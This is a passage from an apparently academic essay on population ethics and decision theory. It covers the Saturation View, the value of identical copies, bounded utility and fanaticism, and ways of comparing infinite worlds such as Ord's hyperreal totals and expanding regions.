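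The assumption is also less plausible for whole lives. A life could combine great joys with great miseries and end up barely worth living, and a population of such lives could be as varied as any other. If experiences are the basic units, a large enough population of these lives can be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Forethought does not find this version of the conclusion repugnant. Making whole lives the basic units raises a different problem, because it would favour people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones, even when the worse-off people would benefit more.

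The upper limit on value also restricts which gambles are worth taking. On the grid, a guaranteed world worth 7.9 is better than any gamble that has less than an 88 per cent chance of success and yields nothing if it fails, however much welfare success would bring. In a well-known argument for taking such gambles, one accepts a 0.1 per cent risk of losing everything in return for ten times as much welfare, then accepts the same trade again, and so on until almost no chance of success remains. Forethought answers that one should stop trading once ten times as much welfare would mostly repeat experiences that are already abundant.

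### Infinite populations

Adding up welfare is not a reliable way to compare worlds with infinite populations. A world with infinitely many people at welfare 2 has the same infinite total as one with infinitely many people at welfare 1, although the world at welfare 2 seems better. If infinitely many people have good lives and infinitely many have bad ones, the total is undefined. And if total welfare is infinite, ending a famine does not change the total.

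On the Saturation View, every world has a finite value because no region can contribute more than its limit. A finite change can improve an infinite world. For example, infinitely many experiences of one side type on the grid are worth 6. Adding one experience at welfare 6, of the type on the opposite side, would light three dark cells halfway and raise the value to 7.5.

This helps only if some regions of the landscape are not yet full. In the simplest version of the theory, a region with infinite intensity is completely full, and nothing further that happens there matters. Forethought concedes that our universe may be infinite and that other civilisations may already have filled every region, in which case no good act would make the world better. The simplest version also gives the same value to an infinite group of people at welfare 2 as to an infinite group at welfare 1 if both groups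 fill the same region.

To solve this, Forethought leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes and infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than any ordinary fraction). Another good experience then adds an infinitesimal amount of value even in a region with infinite intensity. But infinitesimals can only break ties, so any chance, however small, of raising a low-intensity region by an ordinary amount would take priority over certainly helping any finite number of people in a region where intensity is already infinite.

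Forethought sees fewer problems here with the Saturation View than with the philosopher Toby Ord's hyperreal version of total utilitarianism. Ord's theory has to add up welfare in some order, and the order can affect the result. If successive generations have welfare +1, −2, +3, −4 and so on, their total is either an enormous positive or negative number, depending on an arbitrary choice in how the hyperreals are set up. The Saturation View needs no such order, and an arbitrary choice like this can affect only how it breaks ties.

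### Distant lives and very bad worlds

The Saturation View violates separability, as any theory that values variety must, because whether a life is different depends on which other lives exist. The violation is limited, however. If two populations light entirely separate regions, the value of both together is the sum of their separate values. Forethought suggests that each experience reaches only a minute part of the landscape, so small populations would rarely overlap. (The nine-cell grid can't show this, since every type on it reaches the centre.)

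Forethought also suggests that the saturation function is almost linear until there are extremely many near-copies. One candidate is φ(x) = x/(1+x^k)^(1/k). With k = 10, it departs from a straight line by about one part in 10,000 when a region is halfway to its limit. The theory would then agree closely with total utilitarianism for ordinary populations.

The ancient Egyptians would therefore affect today's choices only if people were considering creating lives very similar to theirs and such lives were already extremely common. Forethought finds this acceptable because, if exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new.

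The same reasoning is much less appealing when applied to suffering. Suppose a corner type on the grid already has 396 units of suffering, or 99 in each of its four cells. One more experience at welfare −4 lowers the value of the world by only 0.0004. A single faint pleasure at welfare 0.001, in a centre cell with no other pleasure, raises it by about 0.001. Adding both would therefore make the world better. Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards it as part of the strongest argument against the theory.

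Letting suffering add up without limit would avoid the problem but create others. Guaranteed enormous suffering could then rank above near-certain bliss with a tiny chance of even more suffering. Forethought also argues that every theory with a lower limit on value faces something like cheap suffering if it ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain vast suffering. One option would add a barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. If the existing suffering brings value close enough to the lower limit, the theory ranks that option above doing nothing. The problem is therefore not unique to the Saturation View, but that does not make the verdict easier to accept.

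### Identical copies

An exact copy is the extreme case of repetition. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that everyone on Earth lives in a computer simulation, which a hundred computers are running in sync. The operators are nearly out of money. They can keep one copy running for certain, or gamble on a 1 per cent chance of saving all hundred and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. Each option saves one copy on average, so someone who values every copy equally would be indifferent. Dai strongly prefers to save one copy for certain, and expects most people would too.

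The preference for the certain copy fits diminishing returns in either production or valuation. A hundred computers in perfect step may produce only one experience between them, in which case the other ninety-nine add none of the final good and the diminishing returns are in production. Or they may produce a hundred experiences, with the later ones mattering less, which would place the diminishing returns in valuation.

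One of Dai's readers proposed a variation that works like a background test, in which someone else is running another fifty copies and will certainly continue to do so. The choice between the original options then seems much less important, as we should expect if the main thing is that at least one copy survives. Another reader imagined nine copies of Bob and one Alice, all with equally good lives, and thought that anyone forced to shut down eight of the ten should choose eight Bobs.

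The main counterargument again concerns suffering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom finds it implausible that torturing someone is less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists somewhere else. If he is right, it is hard to explain why a copy of a happy person should count for less than the original.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics raises a further difficulty. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Someone who thinks one surviving copy is nearly as good as many might care little about dying, provided they survive in another branch. Dai does not feel this way. Although an Earth would survive somewhere in both cases, Dai would be much less sad if one of two identical Earths in the galaxy were about to disintegrate than if a quantum coin flip were going to destroy the only Earth on heads.

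Dai is unsure whether this difference in feeling is correct, but does not want to rule it out. It may arise partly because branches diverge. Two Earths in different branches would go on to have different histories, so losing one would mean losing more than a duplicate. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* approaches the tension through a picture deliberately simpler than the real many-worlds interpretation, in which one outcome is twice as likely as another because twice as many otherwise identical copies of a person experience it. If the number of copies did not matter, there would be no obvious reason to care more about the likelier outcome.

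### Whether variety favours concentration

Dai has also suggested that someone might care about the diversity of experience within a single quantum branch. As people settled more stars, each new experience would be more likely to resemble an existing one, so the returns to further settlement would diminish.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who argues that a vast world makes even nonlinear values locally linear, sees no good reason to care about variety per branch rather than variety everywhere. If variety everywhere is what matters, he concludes, local returns to further lives would increase rather than diminish, because it is easier to make lives different from each other when they are all in one place.

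A simple case supports part of this. Suppose there are a thousand equally valuable types of life, and two distant civilisations each create 500 lives, all of different types. If each chooses its types at random, without knowing what the other has chosen, they will cover about 750 types between them. One civilisation creating a thousand lives could cover all thousand.

Concentration is therefore better than dispersal, but this does not by itself make local returns increase. If distant lives already cover half the types and a civilisation can't tell which half, each type it adds has the same 50% chance of being new to the universe, so its returns are linear until it runs out of types. Returns would increase if civilisations tended to start with the same common types and only large ones reached the rare types. Hubinger's argument is therefore stronger as a case against the diminishing returns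 Dai described than as a case for increasing returns.

### A new life that is already common elsewhere

The views differ most clearly over how much value a new good life adds in a universe with many distant people. The table compares this with what the life would add if nobody else existed. For the variable value view, there are 90 billion distant people with the same welfare as the new person, and g is the function used above. For the Saturation View, there are nine distant lives, each a single experience at welfare 6, and the saturation function is the one from the grid.

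| View | Distant lives are of the same type | Distant lives are of unrelated types |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Full value | Full value |
| Variable value view | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| Saturation View | 1/55 | Full value |
| Exact copies add nothing | Nothing if the new life is an exact copy | Full value |

On the variable value view, the distant people reduce the value of every new life at a given welfare level by the same fraction, so they don't affect which of two such lives is better to create. They can still affect whether creating anyone is an improvement, although Tarsney and Thomas show that many non-additive views have the same implications as an additive view when the background population is large enough.

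On the Saturation View, distant people can change which life is better to create. If nine similar lives exist elsewhere, a familiar experience at welfare 6 adds about 0.055. An entirely new kind of experience that reaches six dark cells would add more, even at welfare 0.06. A small new pleasure could therefore add more value than a familiar one a hundred times as great. To avoid this result in ordinary cases, the saturation function must stay almost linear until there are far more than nine near-copies. The donor's choice then depends on whether the universe contains that many, which nobody can observe.

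## The view that total value has a ceiling

Suppose humanity could either be certain of a large, flourishing population living in the solar system for billions of years, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of a future just as good but twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. If value is linear in the number of flourishing lives and the certain future is worth 1, the gamble has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 = 2. So on a linear view humanity should take the gamble, which seems badly wrong to many people.

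Someone may refuse the gamble because they object to the risk, without thinking that lives matter less as they repeat or multiply. They can justify refusing with a bounded utility function, which has a ceiling that no outcome can exceed. If the sure future already has more than half of the highest possible utility, no gamble that yields nothing at least half the time can be better.

An agent with a concave utility function that has no ceiling would also refuse this gamble. If a future x times the size of the sure one has utility log(1+x), the sure future is worth about 0.69 and the gamble 0.30. But the same agent would accept a 10% chance of a future more than 1,023 times the size, and for any smaller chance there is some size that would make the gamble worth taking. Only a ceiling rules out all such gambles. Very large sizes matter in practice because humanity might be able to reach around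 10^22 stars.

The ceiling can belong to either the valuation stage or the risk stage. (Total value can also be finite because the weights given to parts of reality have a finite sum, which requires no curve.)

### Gambles with infinite expected value

The best-known argument for a ceiling comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus invented. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2^n if this happens on flip n. Each possible value of n adds 2^−n × 2^n = 1 to the average prize, so the average is infinite.

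Bernoulli's logarithm solves the original version, in which the prizes are money. To a person with no other wealth, the gamble is worth the same as 4 ducats for certain. But if the prizes are e^(2^n) ducats, their logarithms are 2^n, and the expected utility is infinite again. A similar change to the prizes can make the expected utility infinite for any utility function without an upper limit. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this observation back at least to the mathematician Karl Menger in 1934.

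A gamble with infinite expected utility is better than each of its possible outcomes, since every outcome is finite. If A and B are independent St Petersburg gambles with prizes in units of utility, the owner of B would trade whatever prize it yields for an unplayed A. Yet A cannot be better than B, because both offer the same chances of the same prizes.

Kosonen (2022) shows in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* how someone could exploit this. In the example, you own a ticket for a gamble that pays one happy life more than the St Petersburg gamble on every result. After you learn your result, a trader will offer to exchange it for an unplayed St Petersburg gamble, for a fee of $100. You know you will accept, because any result will be finite. You would then have paid $100 for a slightly worse gamble than the one you started with, so it makes sense to pay the trader $50 now to withdraw the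 offer. But you could have kept the original ticket for free by refusing every offer.

Unbounded utility also conflicts with continuity, one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is worse than B. Let A be the St Petersburg gamble, B a modest benefit and C nothing. Any chance of A has infinite expected utility, so no mixture that includes A is worse than B. Kosonen concludes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require bounded utilities.

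This conclusion assumes that the theory covers gambles with infinitely many outcomes. If it covers only gambles with finitely many, an unbounded function satisfies all four conditions. One could also keep the wider theory and assign zero probability to facing a St Petersburg gamble. Kosonen considers this ad hoc, because probabilities should reflect evidence, and the trouble a gamble would cause for a theory is not evidence that the gamble won't occur.

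### Reckless, timid and non-transitive theories

Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar dilemma without assuming expected utility theory. In their version of the chain of trades that Forethought had to answer, the devil makes the offers to someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person will almost certainly die that night, and has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years.

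Every theory for comparing gambles must respond in at least one of three ways:

- A theory is reckless if, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, some finite payoff at that probability is better than the sure one.
- A theory is timid if it sometimes lets a slight fall in probability outweigh any finite increase in the payoff, however strictly we define "slight".
- A theory is non-transitive if it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

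The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, some increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability. A finite number of such steps can lower the probability from 1 to any positive number, and transitivity implies that the last gamble is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

Under expected utility theory, reckless views are those whose utility has no upper limit, and timid views are those with a ceiling. To see where a timid agent would stop, suppose that N flourishing lives have utility

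U = N/(N+K), with K = 10^10

This function has a ceiling of 1 and reaches half of it at ten billion lives. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives a version of the story in which the tickets save lives. Starting from one life, an agent with this function makes thirteen trades and refuses the fourteenth, because it prefers a 98.7% chance of saving ten trillion lives to a 98.6% chance of saving a hundred trillion.

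There are other ways to be timid, but they seem less promising. Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to the worse outcomes, is still reckless if utility is unbounded, because a large enough prize makes up for any positive weight, however small. Some philosophers would instead ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. One difficulty is that we can describe any outcome in so much detail that each version of it falls below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal by ignoring the extreme ends of each gamble's range of outcomes, except to break ties. But then a chance of creating 10^80 lives, if it is just below the threshold, is no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above it, of creating one life.

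A ceiling also has strange implications at ordinary probabilities. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring a person extremely close to the ceiling, and they must choose between two coin flips. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra happy years add almost nothing to utility, so the extra second of misery can make the second flip worse. Kosonen describes a moral version with a floor under utility, in which one extra lollipop can compensate for an equally likely addition of many unhappy lives. This resembles the "cheap suffering" problem for the Saturation View.

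Beckstead and Thomas also show that a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff for certain. If some finite payoff makes a tiny chance worth taking, then an infinite payoff at the same probability must be at least as attractive.

### How distant lives change the choice

The main objection to a ceiling is that it makes the better choice depend on lives the choice cannot affect. Suppose you can create ten billion flourishing lives for certain or take a 60% chance of creating twenty billion. If nobody else exists, the function above gives the certain option a utility of 0.5 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, so the certain option is better.

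Now add people in another galaxy, who exist whichever option you take. The table shows how much each option adds to expected utility.

| Unaffected distant lives | Ten billion lives for certain | 60% chance of twenty billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 billion | 0.167 | 0.15 |
| 30 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 billion | 0.0076 | 0.0084 |
| 10 trillion | 0.00000100 | 0.00000120 |

The two options are equally good when there are 30 billion distant lives, and the gamble is better when there are more. As with Carl's grants, adding distant lives makes the relevant part of the curve straighter, so the ranking depends more on the average number of lives, which is 12 billion for the gamble and 10 billion for the other option.

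The judgment that made a ceiling attractive also reverses if enough lives exist elsewhere. When nobody else exists, this function ranks a certain future of ten billion lives above a 10% chance of a future twenty times that size. Once there are more than 170 billion lives elsewhere, it ranks the gamble higher, despite the 90% risk of extinction.

Distant lives also reduce the value of the good we can do. In the table, the existence of ten trillion distant lives reduces the value of creating ten billion lives to about a 500,000th of what it was. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible. In their view, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would not be trivial just because many good things happened long ago in remote galaxies.

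The dependence can be more dramatic if we are unsure whether the distant lives exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that ten trillion people flourish in another galaxy. You can choose between two projects, and the events that determine whether those people exist also determine whether each project succeeds. The table gives the total number of lives in each case.

| | Distant people exist (50%) | Nobody there, small project can succeed (0.1%) | Nobody there, neither can succeed (49.9%) |
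|---|---|---|---|
| Small project | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 0 |
| Large project | 10 trillion plus any number you like | 0 | 0 |

The large project is 500 times as likely to succeed and can create any number of lives. But whenever it succeeds, the distant people have already raised utility to 0.999, so it can add at most 0.001. The small project adds 0.999 in the rare case where it works. In expectation, the small project adds about 0.001 and the large one less than 0.0005, so the function ranks the small project higher. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid theory has a case like this, provided that the goods are just as valuable far away.

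A ceiling on total value doesn't prevent people from prioritizing unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report an equally good past but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the reports are true. The other would benefit only a few people, to a similar degree, and only if the conspiracy happened. If the reported past puts the world near the ceiling, the second policy could be better in expectation.

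### The Indology argument

Someone might try to refuse long shots without letting distant lives affect any choice. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues that this leads to a further problem. Wilkinson calls "fanaticism" what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.

The argument starts from background independence, the principle that adding a known set of distant lives to both options never changes which is better. This generalises Parfit's point about Egyptology. Suppose someone accepts this principle and also thinks that saving 1,000 lives for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving any larger number. They must then hold this view about saving lives whatever happened in the ancient past, as long as they know what it was.

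But we know little about how people fared in the ancient Indus Valley, and this uncertainty can make the risky option better. The argument relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some level. Few decision theorists deny that a dominant option is better. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney showed that enough background uncertainty can make a gamble dominant when it would not be on its own.

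Let b be the unknown background value, independent of the choice. A sure gain of v lifts the total past some level u only if b falls short of u by v or less. A gain of V with probability p lifts it past u if b falls short by V or less and the gamble succeeds. The gamble is therefore at least as likely to reach u if

p × P(u−V ≤ b < u) ≥ P(u−v ≤ b < u)

If this holds for every u, and strictly for some, the gamble dominates. For example, let the sure gain be 1,000 lives and the gamble a one-in-a-thousand chance of two million. Suppose b follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a lot of probability far from its centre, and has a 50% chance of being within two million lives of the centre. The inequality then holds at every level, so the gamble is better. (Values of b can be negative, because people in the past may have had bad lives.)

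The person must now choose the gamble. Yet they know that if they spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly what happened there, they would conclude, whatever they found, that the gamble was no better than the sure gain. Wilkinson finds this absurd and thinks we should accept fanaticism instead.

An agent with the function N/(N+K) avoids this inconsistency because it already rejects background independence. Learning about the Indus Valley could change its choice. The argument therefore doesn't refute every bounded view, but shows that most people who want a ceiling can't easily avoid letting distant lives affect their choices.

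### Russell's replies

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principles behind both arguments count against fanaticism as well.

The argument from distant lives applies separability to gambles, assuming that a distant gamble shouldn't affect which of two options is better if it accompanies both. Russell shows that this assumption conflicts with stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives. Let W be a St Petersburg gamble that produces w happy lives, where w is 2, 4, 8 and so on. A separate bonus coin determines the results of two other gambles, X and Y.

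| | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |
| Two copies of W | 2w | 2w |

X has a 1/2 chance of producing one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. W has the same chances but produces one more life in each case, so W is better than X. W is better than Y for the same reason. By separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But the two combinations produce the same number of lives however the coins land.

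Fanatics who accept stochastic dominance must therefore let distant gambles affect their choices too, which weakens the objection to ceilings. But this dependence is more limited for fanatics. The conflict arises only with gambles that have infinitely many outcomes, and Russell shows that fanatics can consistently keep separability for all others. With the function N/(N+K), a known number of distant lives is enough to reverse an ordinary choice. Russell doubts, however, that there is a good reason to accept separability only for gambles with finitely many outcomes.

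Russell's reply to the Indology argument is more direct. The argument assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. But by stochastic dominance, a St Petersburg gamble is worse than a second, independent gamble that pays one more life on every result. A fanatic who learned the second gamble's result would find it no better than the unplayed first gamble, because any such result is finite. By the assumption, the second gamble is then no better than the first. Two of the premises Wilkinson uses to support fanaticism therefore rule it out, so the full set is inconsistent.

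Wilkinson has since argued in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the argument's premises can be justified despite Russell's objection. Tarsney (2023) also argues, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, that intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality. Russell does not claim to have settled the question and thinks that every consistent view is very strange.

Russell also describes two bounded functions that are unaffected by known distant lives. One is U(n) = −2^−n, where n is the number of happy lives. Because it is exponential, adding a background of m lives multiplies every utility by 2^−m and leaves the ranking of options the same. The function has a ceiling, so it avoids fanaticism about good outcomes. But it has no floor if we extend it to negative totals by counting each bad life as −1, so it is fanatical about bad outcomes. Ten bad lives then have utility −1,024 and thirty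 have about −1.07 billion, which makes a one-in-a-million risk of thirty bad lives worse than ten bad lives for certain.

The other function has a separate ceiling for each region and adds the results:

U = u₁(near) + u₂(far)

Here distant lives never affect choices about nearby ones, even if we are uncertain about the distant lives. In the first table, the certain option would always add 0.5 and the gamble 0.4. But the location of lives matters. If both regions use N/(N+K), ten trillion lives in one region have utility 0.999, while the same lives divided equally between the two have utility 1.996. Moving half the population would nearly double the value of the world without making anyone better off. One would also need a principled way to draw the boundaries between regions.

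### Options that are better for no one

If utility is a bounded function of total welfare, it ranks outcomes as total utilitarianism does, and the ceiling affects only choices under risk. Kosonen shows that such a function can favour an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

Suppose total welfare W has utility W/(W+100) and Alice is the only person. A safe option gives her a welfare of 10, and a risky one gives her 20 or 5 with equal probability. The risky option has higher expected welfare and higher expected utility (0.107 compared with 0.091). It is therefore better for Alice, even if risk to her own welfare counts against it as much as this utility function implies.

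Now add other people whom the choice does not affect. Their total welfare will be 900 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails.

| | Total welfare on heads | Total welfare on tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky for Alice | 920 | 5 | 0.475 |
| Safe for Alice | 910 | 10 | 0.496 |

The safe option now has the higher expected utility, even though it is still worse for Alice and no better for anyone else. Her possible gain comes when the others are already doing well, so it counts for very little. Her possible loss counts in full because the others are not doing well when it happens.

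Changing our view about how risk affects Alice's own good does not solve the problem if utility has both a ceiling and a floor. Suppose she can accept a gamble with an equal chance of raising or lowering her welfare by a fixed amount. If accepting were at least as good as declining at every level of background welfare, each step up in total welfare would add at least as much utility as the last, so there could be no ceiling. If declining were at least as good at every level, each step down would remove at least as much utility as the last, so there could be no floor. So whichever option is at least as good for Alice, the other has higher expected utility at some level of background welfare. If the two are equally good for her, adding a tiny bonus to one of them produces the same conflict.

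Harsanyi's theorem implies that anyone who combines a ceiling of this kind with total utilitarianism must reject one of the theorem's premises, and Kosonen's examples show that it is the Pareto premise. This is a serious problem for utilitarians, who often use that premise to argue against egalitarians and prioritarians. Ignoring small probabilities instead would not avoid the problem, since Kosonen finds that this can violate the premise too.

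Total utilitarians could keep the Pareto premise by giving up the ceiling. But if they allow gambles with infinitely many outcomes, they must also give up continuity, which Harsanyi's original proof relies on. They would then need another argument for adding up welfare, and some economists and philosophers have proposed arguments that do not use continuity.

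## The view that lives count by measure, and the problem of infinite worlds

Cosmologists take seriously the possibility that space is infinite and contains infinitely many inhabited planets. If so, total utilitarians can't rank options by total welfare, because every option may lead to the same infinite total. Putting a ceiling on value doesn't solve the problem, because with infinitely many flourishing lives, the function N/(N+K) is already at its ceiling, whatever anyone does.

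Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to total the value in an infinite world. Another approach gives each part of reality a weight, called its measure, with the weights shrinking quickly enough that their sum is finite. Total value can then have a ceiling, even though the existence of other lives doesn't reduce how much any life counts.

### How an infinite world breaks totals

A finite change leaves an infinite total unchanged, so someone who cares only about the total would have to be indifferent between saving a city and destroying it. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. The Saturation View avoids the problem, but views that add up lives need a different solution.

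When infinitely many lives are good and infinitely many are bad, the total is undefined because it depends on the order in which we add. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* gives the example of infinitely many people at welfare 2 and infinitely many at −1. If we add them in the repeating order 2, −1, −1, the running total cycles through 2, 1 and 0 forever. If we add the same people by alternating 2 and −1, it rises without limit. If we add three people at −1 after each person at 2, it falls without limit.

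In infinite worlds, Pareto conflicts with Anonymity, the principle that order doesn't matter. One example is an endless queue in which every fourth person is happy and everyone else is at zero. Making one more person in each group of four happy helps infinitely many people and harms nobody, so by Pareto it is an improvement. But the queues before and after the change both have infinitely many happy people and infinitely many people at zero. We can therefore pair everyone in one queue with someone at the same level in the other, so by Anonymity the queues are equally good.

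A weaker condition, Permutation Invariance, avoids this contradiction. It requires only that the ranking of two worlds stay the same if we rearrange the people in both in the same way. But *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) shows that no ranking that satisfies both this condition and Pareto can compare every pair of worlds.

Suppose an infinite population consists of infinitely many reds, infinitely many blues, and Clara. In one world only the reds are happy, and in another only the blues are. Swapping each red with a blue turns each world into the other, so if we can rank the two worlds at all, they must be equally good. By the same reasoning, a world where the reds and Clara are happy is as good as the one where only the blues are. Making Clara happy as well as the reds would then be no improvement, which violates Pareto.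 Anyone who keeps both conditions must therefore accept that some worlds are incomparable. With one further condition, the most complete ranking still possible is a utilitarian one.

### Adding up only the differences

*On infinite ethics* describes a simple repair, which is to add up only the differences between two outcomes. If infinitely many people are at welfare 1 and an option raises ten of them to 2, the option adds 10.

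Total utilitarians can adopt this without changing their verdicts in finite cases, because the background population cancels out. It is a bigger change for Carl, the donor with the logarithmic valuation. He can't use log(1+B+x) if B is infinite, so he might use log(1+x), where x is the number of people he himself helps, in thousands. His giving then has diminishing returns however large the background population is. But its value now depends on how he divides it into choices, which it wouldn't if his valuation were linear. Ten separate decisions that each help a thousand people are worth 0.69 each, or 6.9 in total, while a single decision to help all ten thousand is worth only 2.4.

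Adding up differences works as long as each choice affects only finitely many lives. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that known physics guarantees this, because nobody can influence anything faster than light and a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information. They calculate a limit of about 10^134 bits for the part of the Milky Way that humanity could reach in 100,000 years. But they assume a single universe, and note that a multiverse would require some way of normalising moral weight. They also don't claim that infinite value has zero probability. And if people far away make the same choices for the same reasons, one could argue that a decision does affect infinitely many lives.

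When two outcomes differ for infinitely many lives, which one is better can depend on whether we compare them person by person or moment by moment. Suppose an infinite line of immortal people all start out happy. On the first day the first person becomes sad forever, on the second day the second person does, and so on. On any day only finitely many people are sad, but each person has finitely many happy days followed by infinitely many sad ones. If we compare this world with one in which happiness and sadness are reversed, the original is better on every day, but the reversed world is better for every person. *Infinite utility* (2021) treats this as a general conflict between Pareto for times and Pareto for persons, and argues that we can avoid the unsettling implications of both approaches.

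### Expanding regions and averages

In 1997 the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed comparing worlds by their total welfare inside a region that grows at the same rate in every direction. One world is better than another if, wherever the region starts, the first world's total eventually stays ahead by more than some fixed amount. A world with everyone at welfare 2 is then better than one with everyone at 1, even though both totals are infinite. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius extended this to gambles by calculating the expected value at each place and then comparing regions. His extension is linear throughout, including in how it treats risk.

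The drawback is that value depends on how close together people live. Suppose an endless line of planets has one utopia every 100 units of distance, and someone moves the planets closer together so that there is one every 99. The number of utopias within distance r along the line rises from r/100 to r/99. If the move also creates a thousand dystopias, each as bad as a utopia is good, it still counts as an improvement, because the extra utopias outnumber the dystopias once r exceeds 9.9 million. Yet nobody in the utopias would notice a difference. *On infinite ethics* considers this a serious objection.

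One could instead divide the total welfare in each region by its volume, or by the number of people in it, and see what the average approaches as the region grows. If a unit of space can hold only so much welfare, the average per unit of space has a ceiling. This average is linear in the density of welfare, but no finite change affects it, so even saving a billion lives would leave the average over infinite space unchanged.

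Average utilitarians can avoid this if their influence is finite. According to Tarsney and Thomas, they should treat the background average as a critical level and add up how far each affected life is above or below it. If the background average is 5, creating a person at welfare 7 adds 2. This method requires the share of people at each welfare level to approach a limit as the region expands, and that limit must be the same wherever the region starts.

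### Ord's finer infinite values

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) still judges a world by its total value, but calculates that total with the hyperreal numbers, which Forethought also considered. The usual arithmetic has only one positive infinity, and adding 1 to it leaves it unchanged. In the hyperreals, adding 1 to an infinite number gives a larger number.

Ord evaluates an endless sequence of utilities by treating the list of its running totals as a single number. The list 1, 2, 3, … is an infinite number called ω.

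| Utility at successive times | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 1 at times 1, 4, 9, 16, …, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 2, … | About √ω |

Adding c to the utility at one time adds c to the value, however large the total is, so value remains linear in utility, as total utilitarians want. Prioritarians can also use the method by applying their concave function to each person's welfare before summing.

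The last row shows that infinitely many good moments can be worth much less than ω. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation with finite energy could have infinitely many years of experience if it hibernated for longer and longer between periods of activity. Ord estimates that this future might be worth only about log ω.

If the method works, it removes one reason for adopting a ceiling. Many theorists bounded utility partly to avoid infinite expected values, and Ord thinks it would be rash to change our values about finite cases to solve a technical problem. However, the method doesn't help those who want a ceiling because they dislike long shots. Any ordinary chance of ω, however small, is still better than any finite payoff. A St Petersburg gamble also has infinite value, so it is worth more than any prize it can pay.

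The method's result depends on the order in which we add. Delaying the sequence 1, 2, 3, … by one step, to make 0, 1, 2, 3, …, lowers its value by ω. Time at least has a natural direction, but for space we have to choose a starting point. In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, Schmied considers this drawback acceptable because any arithmetic in which infinity plus one equals infinity leads to paralysis.

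Even in a fixed order, the value of some sequences, such as 1, −2, 3, −4, …, depends on the arbitrary choice made in setting up the hyperreals. Ord therefore treats a comparison as settled only if every permissible choice gives the same answer. The settled comparisons match those of an older rule, the overtaking criterion, which ranks one sequence above another if its running total eventually stays ahead. The hyperreals also measure how much better one sequence is than another.

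### Why a curve cannot come first

A concave function doesn't by itself solve the problem of an infinite total. If n is infinite, Carl's log(1+n) is infinite too, and N/(N+K) reaches its limit of 1, so no finite change makes a difference to either. If the total is undefined, any function of it is also undefined. We therefore have to choose one of these repairs first, and the choice determines what is left of the curve.

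| Repair | What the concave function applies to | What happens to the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Differences only | The good that a choice adds | It keeps its shape, whatever the background |
| Expanding regions | The total inside each region | Carl's curve becomes straighter as the region grows |
| Averages | The density of welfare | Every finite change produces a tie |
| Ord's values | A number such as ω + x | Finite gains get infinitesimal values, almost in proportion to their size |

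For example, Carl prefers the gamble on forty grants to ten certain ones whenever the background population exceeds four thousand. If he compares expected logarithms region by region, he takes the gamble, because every large enough region includes more than four thousand people. He also takes it if he uses Ord's numbers with a background of ω thousand people, since the ten grants add about 10/ω to his utility and the gamble adds about 20/ω. If he counts only the difference he makes, he chooses the ten certain grants. The curve he started with does not determine which of these methods he should use.

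### Weights with a finite sum

A measure makes the total finite without bending anything. Imagine an endless row of places, each of which can hold one life. Let uᵢ be 1 if there is a flourishing life at place i and 0 if there is not, and let the weights mᵢ be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The value of the world is

V = Σ mᵢuᵢ

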